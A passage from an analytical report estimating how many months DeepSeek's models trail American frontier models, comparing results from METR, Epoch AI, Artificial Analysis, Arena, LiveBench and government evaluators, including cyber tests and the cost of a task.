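METR's tests of agents had put V3 about six months behind the frontier and R1 three to seven months behind. In the summer of 2025, METR also tested R1-0528 and concluded that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable of autonomous work as the frontier models of late 2024. That puts R1-0528 seven months behind if the comparison is with the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or just under six months behind if it is with o1.

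This is slightly longer than the same model's 5.4-month lag on the ECI, but the difference is too small to mean much, since METR's intervals for R1 and its American rivals covered half a year of releases. The agreement is still interesting because METR kept most of its tasks private, while Epoch AI relied largely on published results. On this evidence, DeepSeek trailed by about half a year in May 2025, both at answering questions and at working alone at a computer.

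The ECI also gives a rough idea of how models compare as agents. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point increase corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, V4 Pro's 9.4-point deficit would mean GPT-5.5 could complete tasks nearly four times as long. This estimate extrapolates from older models, and METR's own measurement of a model is much better evidence when one exists.

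### The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index

Artificial Analysis runs benchmarks itself and averages the results into its Intelligence Index. Version 4, introduced in January 2026, has ten tests in four equally weighted groups: agents, coding, general ability and scientific reasoning. The tests include GPQA-Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Terminal-Bench Hard and a set of realistic office tasks from many occupations.

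An average is easier to understand and check than the ECI because it doesn't rely on a statistical model. But when the tests become too easy for the models, the company has to replace them with harder ones. Every model's score then drops, and scores from different versions of the average can't be compared.

In early 2025, R1 scored 60 on the Intelligence Index and o1 scored 62. The May update, R1-0528, scored 68, and o3, then six weeks old, scored 70. Each version of R1 was two points behind OpenAI's best model. On the ECI, R1 is also close to o1, but R1-0528 is five points behind o3 and about level with the older o1. The Intelligence Index then consisted of questions and short programming problems and had no agent tests, which favoured DeepSeek's models.

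By December 2025 the index included agent tests, and V3.2 scored 66. This can't be compared directly with R1-0528's 68 because the test set had changed. On the new version, Gemini 3 Pro led with 73, and Kimi K2 Thinking scored 67.

Artificial Analysis thinks the gap between the leading American and Chinese models has stayed roughly constant. This is compatible with the ECI's finding that DeepSeek fell further behind after R1, because Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai all produced models at least as good as DeepSeek's.

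### Arena and Stanford's 2.7%

Arena calculates all its ratings together from visitors' votes, choosing the ratings whose differences best predict how often each model wins. Because no correct answers are set in advance, Arena is useful for measuring what people like in a chatbot, but much less useful for measuring whether a model can repair a large program.

Stanford's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, used these ratings to put the American lead over China at 2.7% in March 2026. Arena's scale, like the ECI's, has an arbitrary zero, so this percentage does not mean that Chinese models were 97% as good. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave the site's predictions unchanged but shrink the American lead to about 1.6%.

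The difference in points is more informative than the percentage. The top ratings were around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points. Under Arena's rating formula, voters should have preferred the American model about 56% of the time. The lead had been 103 points in January 2024 and 23 points in February 2025, shortly after R1's release.

The 2.7% is the score gap between the top-rated US and Chinese chatbots, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and ByteDance's Dola-Seed 2.0 Preview. It doesn't measure a time lag or DeepSeek's performance, and it predates V4 Pro by a month.

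### The releases side by side

The last table lists the trackers' results for DeepSeek's own models and the lag where the results imply one. A dash means the discussion above does not cover that combination.

| Release | ECI: US model matched and lag | METR: lag | Intelligence Index: score, with a US model of the time | Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | o1-mini, about 4 months | 3 to 4 months in the later tests, 7 in the first | 60 (o1: 62) | Joint first, adjusted for length and formatting |
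| R1-0528 | o1, about 5 months | About 6 to 7 months | 68 (o3: 70) | – |
| V3.1 | o1-mini, about 11 months (doubtful) | – | – | – |
| V3.2-Exp | Gemini 2.5 Pro, about 6 months | – | – | – |
| V3.2 | o3, about 7.5 months | – | 66 on a harder version (Gemini 3 Pro: 73) | – |
| V4 Pro | GPT-5, about 8.5 months | – | – | – |

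## How far behind are the DeepSeek models released since V4 Pro?

Outsiders have tested four DeepSeek models released since the V4 Pro preview of April 2026: V4 Flash 0731, V4 Pro 0813, V4.1 Flash, and V4.1 Flash 1017 (its October update). An indirect comparison of test scores puts V4 Pro 0813 roughly eight months behind American models. The lag of V4.1 Flash is much less certain.

### Scores on the Intelligence Index

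Artificial Analysis scored all four models on its Intelligence Index, but it replaced some of the tests between August and October, so the scores from before and after the change are on different scales.

| Model | Release date in 2026 | Score | American model for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Flash (preview) | 24 April | 40 | – |
| V4 Pro (preview) | 24 April | 44 | – |
| V4 Flash 0731 | 31 July | 50 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 51 |
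| V4 Pro 0813 | 13 August | 53 | GPT-5.6 Luna: 52 |
| V4.1 Flash | 10 September | 40 (newer scale) | – |
| V4.1 Flash 1017 | 17 October | 45 (newer scale) | Best American model: 58 |

On the day V4 Flash 0731 was released, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that it scored 10 points higher than the April version and 6 points higher than the much larger V4 Pro preview. It came within a point of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, released three weeks earlier. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash, released the week before V4 Flash 0731, also scored 50, according to *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again*.

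The match shows that DeepSeek's small model had caught up with small American models, not that DeepSeek was three weeks behind the frontier. Luna and Gemini Flash are fast, cheap models that OpenAI and Google sell alongside stronger ones, and Gemini 3.6 Flash scored no higher than the model it replaced.

V4 Pro 0813 scored 53, one point above Luna and level with GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June, according to a post by Willison. *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed* reported that the model was still roughly 10 points behind the best closed models. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If V4 Pro 0813 also tied with GLM-5.2 on CAISI's tests, it would have been about eight months behind at its release, the same as the preview in April. This estimate combines results from two testers, so it could easily be off by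 a couple of months.

Lags taken directly from the Intelligence Index may also be too short. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 used two indexes to estimate the lag of Kimi K3, which Moonshot AI announced in July. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind based on a preliminary Epoch Capabilities Index score.

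In September, V4.1 Flash scored 40 and became DeepSeek's highest-rated model, according to an Artificial Analysis post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash beats the 1.6T Pro model* (2026). V4 Pro 0813 had scored 53 in August, but harder tests lowered its score to below 40.

The same comparison through GLM-5.2 puts V4.1 Flash less than nine months behind at its release, since V4.1 Flash beat V4 Pro 0813. In DeepSeek's own benchmarks, it also beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then two months old, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which suggests a much shorter lag. Franzen thought the early outside evidence suggested that the model was very good for its price but not clearly ahead in intelligence. The Intelligence Index supports that reading, at least for the October update.

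DeepSeek was confident enough in V4.1 Flash to start retiring V4 Pro. Since 14 September it has sent every V4 Pro request to V4.1 Flash, and it plans to continue until V4.1 Pro is ready.

DeepSeek said its October update to V4.1 Flash completes tasks faster (Riley, 2026, *DeepSeek releases updated V4.1-Flash model it says completes tasks faster*). Artificial Analysis gives the updated model a score of 45, second among large open-weight models (*DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 (max)*). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 that month, fourth overall and 3 points behind the best American model, according to a South Korean technology newspaper (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). If both scores come from the same edition of the index, DeepSeek was 10 points behind Moonshot and 13 behind the best American model, so the 3-point gap describes only China's best model in October.

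DeepSeek does better in some rankings based on people's use of the models. Axios' *DeepSeek's new bargain model accelerates AI's race to zero* reports that V4 Flash 0731 entered Arena's leaderboard for front-end programming (the visible parts of websites and apps) ahead of Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic released Opus 4.8 in late May, so DeepSeek was at most about two months behind on that kind of work. DoNews' *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash登顶Agent Arena开源模型榜首* (2026), a brief that the site labels as machine-written, reports that in October V4.1 Flash 1017 ranked 11th overall and first among open models in Arena's test of agents, which drew on 7,498 real sessions.

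### LiveBench and the 3% gap

Bloomberg Intelligence analyst Robert Lea wrote on 5 October that the best Chinese model trailed its American rivals by 3% in benchmark scores, compared with about 9% in May and 15% early in the year. 凤凰网's *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), a Chinese news report on Lea's findings, traces the comparison to LiveBench.

LiveBench is a public leaderboard that tests models on reasoning, mathematics, programming, data analysis, language and instruction following. It marks answers against known correct ones, without human voters or an AI judge, and averages the results. Its developers regularly add new questions, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training than the questions on older public benchmarks.

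V4.1 Flash scored 81.1, which is 2.3 points (2.8%) below the top Anthropic model's 83.4. It ranked sixth in the world, the highest place for a Chinese model since R1, and two other Chinese models made the top 15. Lea considered V4.1 Flash comparable to the leading systems from Anthropic and OpenAI.

That is a good result for DeepSeek, but the gap looks larger when measured by mistakes. V4.1 Flash lost 18.9 points and the Anthropic model lost 16.6, so DeepSeek's model lost about 14% more. The top six models are within 2.3 points of each other, which suggests that LiveBench no longer separates the leaders well. The gap is 13 points on the Intelligence Index, which had by then dropped GPQA-Diamond and includes long office and programming tasks. This suggests that harder tasks still separate the leading models.

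The 3% gap doesn't tell us how many months behind DeepSeek is either, because that depends on how fast the top American score had been rising. If it had been rising by 2 points a month, DeepSeek would be just over a month behind. If it had been rising by half a point a month, DeepSeek would be nearly five months behind.

The fall from 15% to 3% is better evidence that something changed, because it is too large to be due to rounding. Part of the fall may still come from the test, since scores bunch together near the maximum and the newer questions may favour different models. The comparison is also between the two countries' best models at each date, so it doesn't show that DeepSeek itself closed a gap of 15%.

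It isn't clear whether the newest American models were in the ranking, because the report identifies the leader only as an Anthropic model and doesn't list the others. The ranking could not have included American models released after 5 October. Lea warned that such rankings change, and a single American release could reopen the gap.

### CAISI's tests of other Chinese models

CAISI has not published an evaluation of any DeepSeek model since V4 Pro. As of early December 2026, NIST lists three later assessments of Chinese models: Z.ai's GLM-5.2, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. CAISI has probably concentrated on whichever Chinese model looked strongest at the time, which over the summer was usually not one of DeepSeek's.

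Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June. CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at that point and about level with GPT-5.2, which puts its lag at about six months. Z.ai's own account implied a much shorter lag, since it placed the model's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 was less than three weeks old. But on PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, while the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60%.

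The scores give limited support for treating a lag of six months as clear progress on V4 Pro's eight. CAISI lists eight benchmarks with results for both GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 led by 7 points on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the hacking test, where V4 Pro's 32% is only an estimate. On the other seven, the two models were within about 2 points of each other, and V4 Pro was slightly ahead on PortBench. The July results also leave out ARC-AGI-2, the abstract puzzles on which V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points. The two-month difference may therefore be due as much to the choice of tests as to the models.

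### Cyberattack and defence

CAISI also rated GLM-5.2 on cybersecurity alone and found it level with Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of about four months. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same match in its own tests, which makes the finding more convincing.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July that leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The July estimate rests on two kinds of test and covers both V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

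One test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, which is five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 50 million tokens per task and a larger set of 96 tasks, and each model still matched the same US models, so a small token budget doesn't explain V4 Pro's result on these tasks.

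The other, "The Last Ones", was a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a lag of just under seven months. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a seven-month-old model that was not at the cyber frontier even when it was new.

The headline range of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and more than seven months behind on the network attack. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and because a model can get stuck on them through poor planning rather than poor hacking. It also thinks its setup slightly underrates open models, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

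AISI warned that the narrower gap might not last. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had seen, and it didn't know whether open models would make similar jumps.

Kimi K3 was an early test of that, and it fell well short. On ExploitBench, which asks a model to build working attacks on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, which reported on the joint British and American evaluation. K3 never reached the most serious level, at which an attacker can run any code on the target. The American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

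K3 did better on the simulated network, where UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so this doesn't show that K3 could break into a well-protected company. The two institutes didn't say how many months K3 lags, and its hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests.

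Z.ai's GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. The company held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safeguards because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) gives Z.ai's ExploitBench result for the model as 54.4%, more than double its predecessor's. Mythos Preview scored 57% in CAISI's July report, so if Z.ai's and CAISI's setups are comparable, GLM-5.3 nearly matched a four-month-old American model. It was still far below the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in the comparison with K3.

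DeepSeek's models had done worst in cybersecurity in both CAISI evaluations, but its latest model has done very well on a different sort of cyber test. In October, V4.1 Flash 1017 came second of all models on Artificial Analysis's new Cyber Index, completing 57% of the tasks, and first among open models, according to 박.

However, the index measures defence, using three benchmarks on finding and fixing vulnerabilities (Artificial Analysis, 2026), while ExploitBench and the simulated network require a model to carry out an attack. A model can be good at finding and fixing flaws without being able to exploit them. Safeguards may also affect the results, because CAISI and AISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards and Artificial Analysis presumably did not. No government has published results for V4.1 Flash on the attack tests, where V4 Pro was weakest.

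## Why do estimates for the same model differ so much?

Estimates of V4 Pro's lag differ mainly because they are based on different tests and different rules for converting scores into months. Training aimed at public benchmarks probably explains some of the remaining difference. Agent software and token budgets seem to matter less. Outsiders can only guess how much the American companies' unreleased models would change the estimates.

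The estimates also cover different things.

| Source | Lag | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's reading of DeepSeek's scores | About 2 months | V4 Pro on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported |
| DeepSeek | 3 to 6 months | V4 Pro on reasoning benchmarks |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | 4 months | The best open-weight models from January to May |
| AISI | 5 months to over 7 | V4 Pro on cyberattack tasks |
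| CAISI | About 8 months | V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields |
| Epoch AI's September 2026 data | About 8.6 months | V4 Pro on the ECI, matched to GPT-5 |

The last two measure V4 Pro's general ability on sets of tests that DeepSeek did not choose, and they nearly agree. Epoch AI had not yet scored V4 Pro, so the four-month figure is not an estimate for that model.

### DeepSeek's own estimate

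*DeepSeek-V4* gives its estimate of a three-to-six-month lag only in a paragraph about reasoning, though people often quote it as the lag of the whole model, as Chris McGuire did in the Council on Foreign Relations commentary. DeepSeek wrote there that V4 Pro beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on standard reasoning benchmarks but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When V4 Pro came out, GPT-5.2 was 4.4 months old and Gemini 3.1 Pro was 2.1 months old, so the comparison implies a lag of two to four and a half months. DeepSeek's estimate is slightly higher, and the company didn't explain how it arrived at it.

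DeepSeek made a weaker claim about agents. In its internal tests, V4 Pro beat Claude Sonnet 4.5, then almost seven months old, and approached Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months old. These results suggest a lag of five to seven months, much closer to CAISI's figure.

The two-month estimate comes from DeepSeek's main table of scores, which compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. V4 Pro outscored Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 benchmarks with results for both, and GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17, with one tie. Many of its losses were narrow, so CAISI was only slightly generous in calling the models about equally capable on this evidence. The table leaves out GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released only a day before V4 Pro.

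### The choice of tests

DeepSeek and CAISI had only two benchmarks in common, GPQA-Diamond and SWE-Bench Verified. Both measured V4 Pro at 90% on GPQA-Diamond. Their SWE-Bench Verified scores differed by almost 7 points, but most of the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates comes from benchmarks that only one of them used.

DeepSeek reported 22 results, but none on cyberattacks or abstract puzzles, which together make up 40% of CAISI's weighting. Without the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst, CAISI's results would also have put it almost level with Opus 4.6. Both selections skew the comparison, DeepSeek's towards a smaller gap and CAISI's towards a larger one. DeepSeek's list is more useful to someone who wants help with mathematics, and CAISI's to a government worried about hacking.

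Tests that are too easy also make V4 Pro look closer to the American models. On the February 2026 round of HMMT, a mathematics competition for school students, V4 Pro scored 95.2% and the three American models scored between 94.7% and 97.7%. On Apex, a much harder set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 38.3%, against 54.1% for GPT-5.4 and 60.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. DeepSeek published both results in the same table. V4 Pro was slightly ahead of Gemini on HMMT but 23 points behind it on Apex.

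This ceiling mostly misleads people who compare raw scores or simple averages. CAISI's and Epoch AI's statistical methods give little weight to a test that nearly every model passes, so the ceiling probably affects the two-month estimate more than the longer ones.

### Public tests and held-out tests

The best evidence on contamination covers open-weight models in general. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, estimates that open models lag by four to six months on nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on eight private ones.

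For most benchmarks, the method measures the time from when a closed model first passes each multiple of 5% to when an open model passes the same mark. This produced about 110 gaps. Both the public and the private gaps were smallest around the release of R1 and have grown since.

A developer can raise its public scores without training on the actual questions. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can train a model on practice tasks built to closely resemble a benchmark. The model then improves at that kind of task, perhaps more than at the work the benchmark was meant to represent. A search of the training data for copied questions would not reveal this.

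Contamination and tuning probably don't explain all of the four-month difference between public and private tests. The private group contains all three benchmarks that the post classes as reasoning, so the groups differ in subject as well as secrecy. Some of the private tests may also favour American models. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems. The ARC Prize Foundation has to send its semi-private puzzles to American companies' servers to test their models, which creates a risk of leaks. If that access or a leak helped an American model reach a score early, the measured lag would be too long.

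The post's figures can also exceed the lag of any one model. A reader calculated in the comments that a V4 Pro score between 40% and 52% on ARC-AGI-2, a range that includes CAISI's 46%, would close time gaps that Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.5 had opened five months earlier, along with older ones that the reader put at eight to nine months. One of the post's authors agreed. V4 Pro's own lag on the test would be five months, but the post would count the older gaps too. A large difference in scores can also go with a fairly short lag. V4 Pro was 33 points behind GPT-5.5 on these puzzles, but American models had improved at them very quickly.

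The evidence that V4 Pro was tuned to public benchmarks is mixed. Its software results in CAISI's tests are consistent with such tuning, but it also fell far behind on Apex and CTF-Archive-Diamond, which are hard public benchmarks. A more direct check would be to give V4 Pro paraphrased or unpublished versions of public questions, as METR did with V3, but CAISI didn't report doing this.

Later results also suggest that less familiar tests produce longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a September 2026 test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs, on which open models trailed by about seven months. In October, Epoch estimated that the best open model trailed by six to seven months on cyber tasks. Both lags are longer than Epoch's four-month general average for the spring. Public benchmarks therefore probably make DeepSeek look closer to the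 frontier than it is, by less than the post's four months.

### Test conditions

The reasoning setting can change a model's score substantially. V4 Pro scored 72.9% on GPQA-Diamond with thinking switched off and 90.1% at maximum effort. The lower score is about what OpenAI reported for o1-preview nineteen months earlier. On Apex, the same change in setting raised V4 Pro's score from 0.4% to 38.3%. Testing with thinking off would therefore make DeepSeek look much farther behind. But DeepSeek and CAISI both based their main comparisons on the maximum setting, so the setting doesn't explain why their estimates differ.

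Differences in agent software and token budgets explain a little of the variation. On SWE-Bench Verified, DeepSeek reported 80.6% for V4 Pro and 80.8% for Opus 4.6, while CAISI got 74% and 79%. V4 Pro's score dropped more than Opus's in CAISI's set-up, which widened the gap from 0.2 points to about 5.

Brand and Lambert argued that CAISI underrated models because its agent software was too simple. But DeepSeek's was also simple, with only a command line and a file-editing tool. V4 Pro may have done worse in CAISI's tests because CAISI set a fixed token budget for the whole task, while DeepSeek allowed up to 500 steps and a context of 512,000 tokens.

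The effect is too small to account for six months. If better conditions had raised V4 Pro's score by 5 points on each of CAISI's three agent tests and left Opus 4.6's scores unchanged, V4 Pro's average deficit to Opus would have fallen by only 2 points, from 7.7 to 5.7, because those tests together carry 40% of the weight.

Hosting can matter more, because anyone can host an open-weight model and some companies do it badly. The Decoder reported that Epoch AI tested GLM-4.6, an older Z.ai model, through 15 providers. The model's score on GPQA-Diamond ranged from around 80% to below 40%, because of faults such as truncated answers and wrongly transmitted settings. CAISI avoided this problem by running V4 Pro itself.

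METR, Epoch AI and the WeirdML team use outside hosts to avoid showing DeepSeek their private questions, so a faulty host could exaggerate the lag on private tests in particular. AISI also used outside hosts. V4 Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, and AISI tried those tasks again. Counting each refusal as a failure would have made the model look less capable.

### From points to months

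Even people who agree on the scores can disagree about the months. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of four months, or 8 ECI points. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier rises by 14 points a year, and at that pace 8 points take

8 / 14 × 12 ≈ 6.9 months

At a pace of 15 points a year, an 8-point gap equals 6.4 months. Epoch AI also compared the 8 points to the step from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart, on 7 August 2025 and 23 April 2026. The same gap can therefore equal four, 6.4 or 8.5 months, depending on how points are converted to time.

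The four-month figure is the shortest mainly because Epoch AI allowed for chance when it matched dates. Without that allowance, the lag was six months. The 6.9-month figure has no such allowance. It is the average difference between the models' estimated scores, 8 points, divided by a rate of progress of 14 points a year. Most of the remaining gap between six and 6.9 months probably arises because companies release models in steps, while the yearly rate assumes steady progress.

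The eight and a half months are longer because the best model OpenAI released that day was GPT-5.5 Pro, not the ordinary GPT-5.5. In Epoch AI's September data, GPT-5 is almost exactly on the frontier's trend line, but GPT-5.5 is about 1.5 points below it, equivalent to more than a month of progress. Progress from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was therefore slower than the frontier's usual rate.

The value of a point on Epoch AI's scale also changes over time, because the group refits the scale as new results arrive. In October 2025, Epoch equated a three-month lag with 7 points and compared that to the step from o3 to GPT-5. In its September 2026 data, the step between those two models is only 3 points. It is therefore risky to convert a gap in points from one edition into months using the pace from another.

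The choice of rule has a large effect on V4 Pro's lag. All figures below use its score of 149.2 in the September data and its release date of 24 April 2026.

| Rule for measuring the lag | Reference point | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|
| Count from the last day the best US model was not clearly better | The day before Gemini 3 Pro's release, 17 November 2025 | 5.2 |
| Count from the release of the newest record-setting US model that was not clearly better | GPT-5 Pro, 7 October 2025 | 6.6 |
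| Count from the release of the newest record-setting US model no more than one point ahead | GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 8.6 |
| Count from when the US trend line reached V4 Pro's score | 17 July 2025 | 9.2 |
| Count from the release of the newest record-setting US model that V4 Pro outscored | o3-pro, 10 June 2025 | 10.5 |
| Divide the gap to GPT-5.5 Pro by 14 points a year | 12.5 points | 10.7 |

"Clearly better" here means the two models' 90% intervals don't overlap. Gemini 3 Pro's interval starts just above the top of V4 Pro's, while GPT-5 Pro's overlaps V4 Pro's. The 5.2 months in the first row is close to what Epoch AI's May method would give.

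Each of these rules is defensible, but their estimates span more than five months, almost as much as the difference between the two-month and eight-month estimates. Giving DeepSeek the benefit of the doubt makes it look closer, while requiring it to beat an American model outright makes it look farther behind. scaling01 prefers trend lines because they don't depend on which model is nearest, though they can hide a sudden change of pace. For V4 Pro, matching it to GPT-5 seems a reasonable middle course because their scores are less than a point apart.

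The rule explains much of the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight. Most of the rest comes from which models the estimates covered, because Moonshot AI and Z.ai had slightly better open-weight models than V4 Pro that spring.

### Unreleased models and previews

All these estimates count from public release dates, but American companies finish their models before then. Anthropic's employees had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, exactly two months before DeepSeek released V4 Pro. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and released Claude Fable 5, a related model, on 9 June.

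Including Mythos Preview would make DeepSeek look only slightly farther behind in points, because GPT-5.5 Pro was nearly as strong and already on sale when V4 Pro came out. scaling01 estimated Mythos Preview's ECI at 161, with a range of 158 to 166, about a point above Fable 5 in the data available that July. Including it wouldn't change the lag in time, because American companies had reached V4 Pro's level in 2025.

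The lag would change if one counted from when each company finished its model:

lag between finished models = lag between releases + US delay − DeepSeek's delay

US labs can take months to release a model after they finish training it. Cloutier and colleagues put this delay at 218 days for GPT-4, and at 114 days between Mythos and Fable if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February. If OpenAI had held GPT-5 for as long as GPT-4 and DeepSeek had released V4 Pro at once, the lag counted from completion would be almost 16 months instead of 8.6. But DeepSeek must also have spent some time preparing its model, so the lag would change only by the difference between the two delays. scaling01 guesses that more thorough safety testing in the US might add about a month. Counting from completion would probably make DeepSeek look farther behind, but there is no good public evidence of how much.

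V4 Pro was also a preview, so CAISI tested a model that DeepSeek had not finished improving. The official version, V4 Pro 0813, scores 155.2 on Epoch AI's index, 6 points above the preview. That is slightly higher than GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released eight months earlier. Matching the official version to GPT-5.2 Pro, as the preview was matched to GPT-5, puts DeepSeek's lag at 8.1 months in August, compared with 8.6 months in April.

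Mixing up the two versions would distort the estimated lag. Combining the August score with the April release date would give 4.4 months, and treating the preview as DeepSeek's best model in August would give about a year. With each version matched to its own release date, the preview's lag is only about two weeks longer than the August version's.

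## How does the comparison change when cost is counted?

DeepSeek compares much better with American models when cost is counted. In August 2026, its small V4 Flash model scored about as well as a small OpenAI model and cost less than half as much to use. American models were still better for jobs on which a customer would pay a dollar or more. Both sides have since changed their prices, and it is no longer clear that DeepSeek gives the best performance for a few cents.

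Customers pay to use a model, usually by the token, while the developer pays to train it before it has any customers. The well-known figure of about $5.6 million for V3 is a training cost and doesn't directly determine what V3 costs to use.

### From the price of a token to the cost of a task

The most striking comparisons use the price per token. When V4 Flash 0731 came out, Axios pointed out that DeepSeek charged about 28 cents for an amount of output that cost $25 on Claude Opus 4.8, a discount of 99%. But that is the same amount of text, and the two models may need very different amounts of text to do the same job. Companies also charge for what a model reads as well as for what it writes. The bill for a task is

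cost = (fresh input tokens × price) + (cached input tokens × price) + (output tokens × price)

Cached input is text the model has already processed. An agent resends its whole history to the model at every step, so the company stores the results of earlier processing and charges much less to reuse them.

DeepSeek discounts cached text by about 98%, compared with 90% at most companies. In Franzen's example, an agent rereads a history of 500,000 tokens a hundred times. The rereading costs 15 cents on V4.1 Flash at off-peak hours, $20 on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $25 on Claude Opus 5.

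Most of the tokens in long agent jobs are input that the model rereads. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813の知能、性能、料金の分析*, V4 Pro 0813 processed about 13 billion input tokens on the company's Intelligence Index and generated 119 million output tokens, a ratio of roughly 109 to 1. At DeepSeek's peak-hour prices, the output cost about $470. The input cost at least $570, even if every token was billed at the cached rate, so a comparison of output prices alone would leave out more than half of the bill.

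DeepSeek's models also tend to write long outputs. Zhou and colleagues estimate that R1-0528 was more than three times as wordy as Claude. According to Artificial Analysis' *DeepSeek is back among the leading open weights models* (2026), V4 Pro used 190 million output tokens on the index in April 2026, making it one of the wordiest models tested. Running the index on V4 Pro cost $1,071, less than a quarter of the $4,811 for Claude Opus 4.7 but 15 times the $71 for DeepSeek's V3.2. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored two points higher than V4 Pro and cost $948 to run.

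### CAISI's two answers

CAISI has compared the cost of using DeepSeek's models with that of American ones twice, and got opposite answers.

In September 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that GPT-5-mini cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek V3.1 for similar results, Axios reported. The average covers 13 benchmarks, according to NIST.

The day before that result was published, DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp and cut its prices by more than half. If V3.2-Exp needed as many tokens as V3.1, and if CAISI had used DeepSeek's own prices, DeepSeek's cost would have fallen from 1.54 times the mini's to at most 0.77 times.

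In May 2026 CAISI found that V4 Pro cost less than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. Across the seven, it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% dearer. NIST gives the prices CAISI used, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Fresh input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 1.74 | 0.0145 | 3.48 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.75 | 0.075 | 4.50 |

V4 Pro cost more than twice as much as the mini for fresh input, about a fifth as much for cached input and 23% less for output. Which model is cheaper therefore depends on the task. The next table applies these prices to three invented tasks, assuming both models use the same number of tokens.

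| Task | Fresh input tokens | Cached input tokens | Output tokens | V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard mathematics problem | 1,000 | 0 | 20,000 | 7.1 cents | 9.1 cents |
| Question about a long document | 200,000 | 0 | 2,000 | 35.5 cents | 15.9 cents |
| Agent working on a program | 50,000 | 1,000,000 | 30,000 | 20.6 cents | 24.8 cents |

The models don't use the same number of tokens. On the mathematics problem, where output accounts for nearly all the cost, V4 Pro is cheaper only if it writes less than about 1.3 times as much as the mini (4.50 / 3.48 ≈ 1.29), which is a small margin for a model that reasons at such length. If the mini needs 20,000 tokens, V4 Pro loses its price advantage at about 26,000.

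### Weaknesses in CAISI's method

CAISI chose the American model by excluding those that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks and those that cost significantly more per token. Only GPT-5.4 mini was left. The two models are reasonably well matched, with ability scores of 749 and 800, but the second filter relies on price per token, the measure that a cost comparison is supposed to improve on. A stronger American model with more expensive tokens might have finished the same tasks using far fewer of them, especially at a low reasoning setting. CAISI's procedure would have excluded that model without checking what it cost to complete the tasks.

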